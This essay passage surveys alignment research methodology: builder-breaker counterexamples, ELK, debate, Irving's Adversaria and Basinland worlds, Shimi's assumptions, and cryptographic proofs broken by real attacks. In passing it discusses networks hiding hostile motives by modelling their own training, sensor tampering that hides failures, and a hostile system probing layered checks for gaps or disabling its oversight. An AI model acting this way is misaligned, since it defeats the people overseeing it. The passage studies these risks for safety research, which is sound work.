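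Demski answered that the builder is free to say all of this. He compared the method to a search that explores promising options first and returns to the neglected ones if the others disappoint. The builder can reply to a counterexample with a probability, as with the coins that might all land tails. If the breaker finds a testable assumption, the builder can test it next. Demski suspected that Turner had noticed people's bad habit of treating counterexamples as conclusive and never returning to the rejected proposals. Turner agreed that he had been criticizing the method as he remembered people practising it, rather than in its ideal form.

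They still disagreed about how much today's experiments can show. Demski admitted he was biased against them, because he doesn't see how to generalize with confidence from current networks to highly capable ones. A large enough network might by chance contain a small part that already models the training process, and training could then strengthen it. Turner replied that this argument would count against every possible way of scoring a network. He also thought it singled out one hypothesis from a huge range. Early training mostly builds simple features, such as edge detectors, and these steer what the network learns later.

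Demski considered simplicity the crux. He would regard the problem of hidden hostile motives as basically solved if people had a measure of simplicity that reliably excluded networks that model their own training, but he knew of no such measure. The shortest program that predicts a large amount of data from our universe may well contain a model of the universe, including the training.

Turner and Demski also disagreed about how much harm one bad motive does. Turner expects an agent with several motives to choose plans that many of them support. Demski pointed out that an agent that maximizes expected value may sacrifice one possible goal for another. Suppose option A is worth 1 under the first goal and 2 under the second, and option B is worth 2 and 1. If the first goal has a probability of 51 percent, A is worth 1.49 on average and B is worth 1.51, so the agent always picks B. An agent that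 bargained between the two goals would flip a coin. Demski would welcome such an agent but doubts that reinforcement learning produces one by default.

Both of them treat a counterexample as a question that the builder may answer. Demski wants a more rigorous answer, because people might get only one chance. If no proposal can meet that standard, he thinks it is best not to build the system, just as someone with no training who is told to design a bridge by tomorrow should probably not do it.

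Turner's complaint about practice is fair in some cases. For example, nobody could have won ARC's ELK contest by showing that a simple method usually works.

### Hard problems and easy ones

Wentworth worries about the opposite mistake. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compares most alignment researchers to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight because that is where he can see. In his example, a new researcher named Alice spends a few months on ELK, realizes she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and produces some small results, so he continues and his funders keep paying him.

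This process can shape a whole field even if nobody misjudges how important each problem is. Suppose 100 people start on ELK and 100 on debate, and each year 80 percent of the ELK group leaves but only 20 percent of the debate group does. After three years, about one person is still working on ELK and 51 on debate, regardless of which problem matters more.

Wentworth also describes Carol, who notices that tampering with the sensors could make a failure undetectable. She briefly wonders how to solve ELK without trusting the sensors at all, sees no way to begin, and returns to something easier. Afterwards she may justify this by adding an assumption that simplifies the problem. Wentworth thinks a counterexample like sensor tampering shows where work is needed, but that people too often treat it as a reason to study something else.

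Wentworth says he assumes that most of the field works this way, and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. The essay explains how a field could end up avoiding its hardest problems, but doesn't establish that alignment research has. A later reviewer thought much of what Wentworth criticizes is a sensible preference for problems people can make progress on.

A supporter of experimental work goes further, replying that the theoretical objections to ELK and debate are worst-case arguments, not theorems that exclude whole classes of solutions. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is hard in general, yet fast algorithms exist for some restricted versions of the problem. Similarly, imperfect forms of ELK and debate might work on the networks people actually train. Developers could combine them with other imperfect methods to align a system just capable enough to help with further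 alignment research. On this view, researchers who stopped at the first objection would never learn whether these methods work in practice.

Later results partly support each side. Researchers found debate protocols that deal with obfuscated arguments, which once looked like a good reason to give up on debate. These protocols exclude delicate arguments, but they are progress on a hard part of the problem, so debate was a poor example for Wentworth to choose. Alice's judgement looks better, since the ELK contest ended without a method that survived every counterexample.

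How well imperfect methods combine depends on how much their mistakes overlap. Suppose three checks each miss 10 percent of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, only 1 in 1,000 harmful actions gets past all three. If all three miss the same actions, 1 in 10 does. Even with independent misses, a hostile system that can examine 10,000 harmful actions will find about ten that pass.

### Adversaria and Basinland

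In an October 2025 talk, which Edmund Lau wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Irving, one of the inventors of debate, described two worlds in which such a combination would differ greatly in value. In Adversaria, alignment is a security problem. Capable systems find and exploit any gap between what people specified and what they meant, a single weakness can be fatal, and a partial solution is dangerous because it makes people feel safe. In Basinland, alignment is hard, but nothing is working against the people trying to solve it. Training has regions, or basins, where a nearly aligned system tends to become more aligned, and several partial solutions together can get a system into one.

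Suppose each round of automated correction turns a flaw of size e into one of size 2e². A flaw of 0.4 becomes 0.32, then 0.20, 0.08 and 0.01, while a flaw of 0.6 becomes 0.72 and then 1.04. Correction shrinks any flaw below 0.5 and enlarges any flaw above it, so 0.5 is the edge of the basin within which the system corrects itself. A critic who produces the 0.6 case has shown that the basin has an edge, and that developers need to measure the size of the initial flaw. They can still use the method if they can show that this flaw is well below 0.5.

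In Adversaria the same counterexample would be close to decisive, because the system would look for ways to push the flaw above 0.5.

Irving doesn't claim to know which world is ours, and how people train and use AI may partly determine it. He takes the idea of naming possible worlds from the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five worlds that differ in which problems are hard for computers. The purpose was to identify the questions that separate the worlds, not to pick one. For alignment, Irving suggests asking which kinds of training make good behaviour robust and whether oversight can keep working beyond human ability. He prefers methods that would help in either world, such as tools for understanding how a network works internally.

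We could also be in Basinland without knowing it. Someone who says that partial solutions add up is assuming that we are, and a worst-case researcher can reasonably ask for evidence. A critic who treats every gap as fatal is assuming that we are in Adversaria, and should have evidence for that too.

### Assumptions that usually make testing safe

Engineers in most fields tolerate counterexamples because they can test a design, watch it fail and improve it. Adam Shimi's *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, written at Conjecture, lists six assumptions behind ordinary research and explains why each may fail for AI.

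- **Boundedness.** A bridge designer knows roughly how much weight the bridge must carry. Nobody has a useful upper limit on how strongly a future AI system will optimize.
- **Direct access.** Researchers can usually experiment on the thing they study, but the systems that worry Shimi most don't exist yet.
- **Iteration.** Parts of the Saturn V rocket broke constantly, and engineers kept testing and fixing them until they held. A catastrophe might leave no second attempt.
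- **Relaxed ergodicity.** Scientists often predict a system's future by averaging over what it could do now. Strong optimization can make a very improbable state the usual one.
- **Closedness.** A simplified model can omit whatever a system later exploits. For instance, attackers have recovered secret keys by measuring how much power a processor uses.
- **Newtonian reactions.** Pushing on a system should have a predictable effect. A cancer may respond to a drug that blocks one signalling pathway by relying on another.

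These failures make one another worse. If nobody can limit the damage from a first attempt, trial and error isn't safe, so people can't wait until the dangerous systems exist before they study them.

Shimi asks readers to argue for whichever of the six assumptions they use, not to accept that all six fail. On boundedness, for example, he accepts a method that works without a limit, evidence of a natural limit, or a way to enforce one. Assuming a limit because it makes a proof work is wishful thinking, unless the assumption is a first step towards one of these.

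The list is most useful for judging replies to a counterexample. A builder who says that people will notice the problem and fix it has assumed iteration. Turner's proposed experiment depends on direct access and something like ergodicity, because it uses how concepts develop in present networks to predict how they will develop in stronger ones. Direct access is a better assumption than when Shimi wrote, because researchers now have far more capable systems to study. Iteration remains the crucial assumption, and it is much safer to make about a system that answers questions in a laboratory than about one that could disable its own oversight.

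### Proofs that miss real attacks

Cryptographers have the most experience requiring designs to survive an opponent, and their record is mixed. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could break his encryption system could also factor a large number, which nobody knows how to do quickly. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* uses this system to show why the phrase "provably secure" can mislead.

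In Rabin's scheme, the sender encrypts a message by squaring it and keeping the remainder after dividing by n. Let n be 77, and suppose an attacker can persuade the owner to decrypt one number. The attacker picks 10, squares it to get 100, and sends the remainder, 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave 23: 10, 32, 45 and 67. The owner's answer is one of these. If it is 45, the difference from 10 is 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77. If it is 32, the difference is 22, which reveals the factor 11. The other two answers don't help, so the attacker succeeds half the time. Rabin's proof that breaking the encryption amounts to factoring n is still correct, but here the owner does the decrypting for the attacker.

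In *My research methodology*, Christiano cited early cryptography as a precedent for his approach. The field's founders began with informal stories about how someone might learn a secret, and precise definitions came later. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, asked why this comparison didn't make Christiano much more pessimistic about alignment. Dai also asked whether Christiano would want "alignment proofs" before letting a system become superintelligent, and what he would do if they proved infeasible.

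One test case was SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Callas (2017), in *Security proofs prove non-failproof*, calls its security proof marvellous but notes that Kenny Paterson and his colleagues found a hole anyway. The proof treated each encrypted packet as arriving whole. In practice, the receiving computer decrypted the packet's length first, then waited for that many bytes before checking for tampering. An attacker could resend a captured block as the start of a new packet and add bytes until the connection failed. The number of bytes revealed what the computer had read as the length, and with it part of the secret text. Each attempt had about a 1 in 262,000 chance of recovering 32 bits, compared with 1 in 4.3 billion for a guess.

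Christiano replied that theorists can usually describe attacks that a real system's security proof doesn't cover, and that these holes remain because people give security a low priority. He guessed that someone already knew of a material weakness in the proof for SSH, or that an interested outsider could find one with moderate effort. He conceded that he might become more pessimistic if he worked through cases where the errors were subtle and surprising. He also doubted the comparison between alignment and cryptography, because alignment researchers are mainly trying to avoid creating an adversary, while cryptographers defend against one that already exists.

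His reply fits SSH fairly well, since the gap between whole packets and a stream of bytes is easy to understand once someone points it out. But the attack came years after the proof, so even a gap that is easy to understand can take too long to find. A delay that long could matter much more in alignment.

A more recent case shows that an attack on a standard system can follow counterexamples that seem contrived. In some proof systems, a verifier sends the prover random challenges that the prover can't predict. The Fiat–Shamir method replaces these challenges with the output of a hash function, a fixed rule that scrambles its input. The usual security proofs idealize this function as perfectly random. For about twenty years, the known counterexamples were protocols designed to fail. Then, as *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)* explains, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov found an attack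 on a standard protocol. Whatever hash function the designers choose, an attacker can write a program and produce a proof, which the verifier accepts, that the program gave an output it never gave.

The attack depends on a specially written program, so a user who accepts programs only from trusted authors is at less risk. But the artificial counterexamples had exposed the weak point, the assumption that a fixed rule behaves like a random one. Users of the standard protocol could have taken them as a reason to look for a realistic attack, even though none showed that the protocol was broken.

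Christiano's plan for a promising alignment method includes a similar search. Before using the method where failure would be catastrophic, he would want people to prove whatever properties they can and demonstrate how the system could fail if a key claim were wrong. He would also change the training in the worst ways that the safety argument still permits, then test the resulting system on inputs chosen to make it fail.
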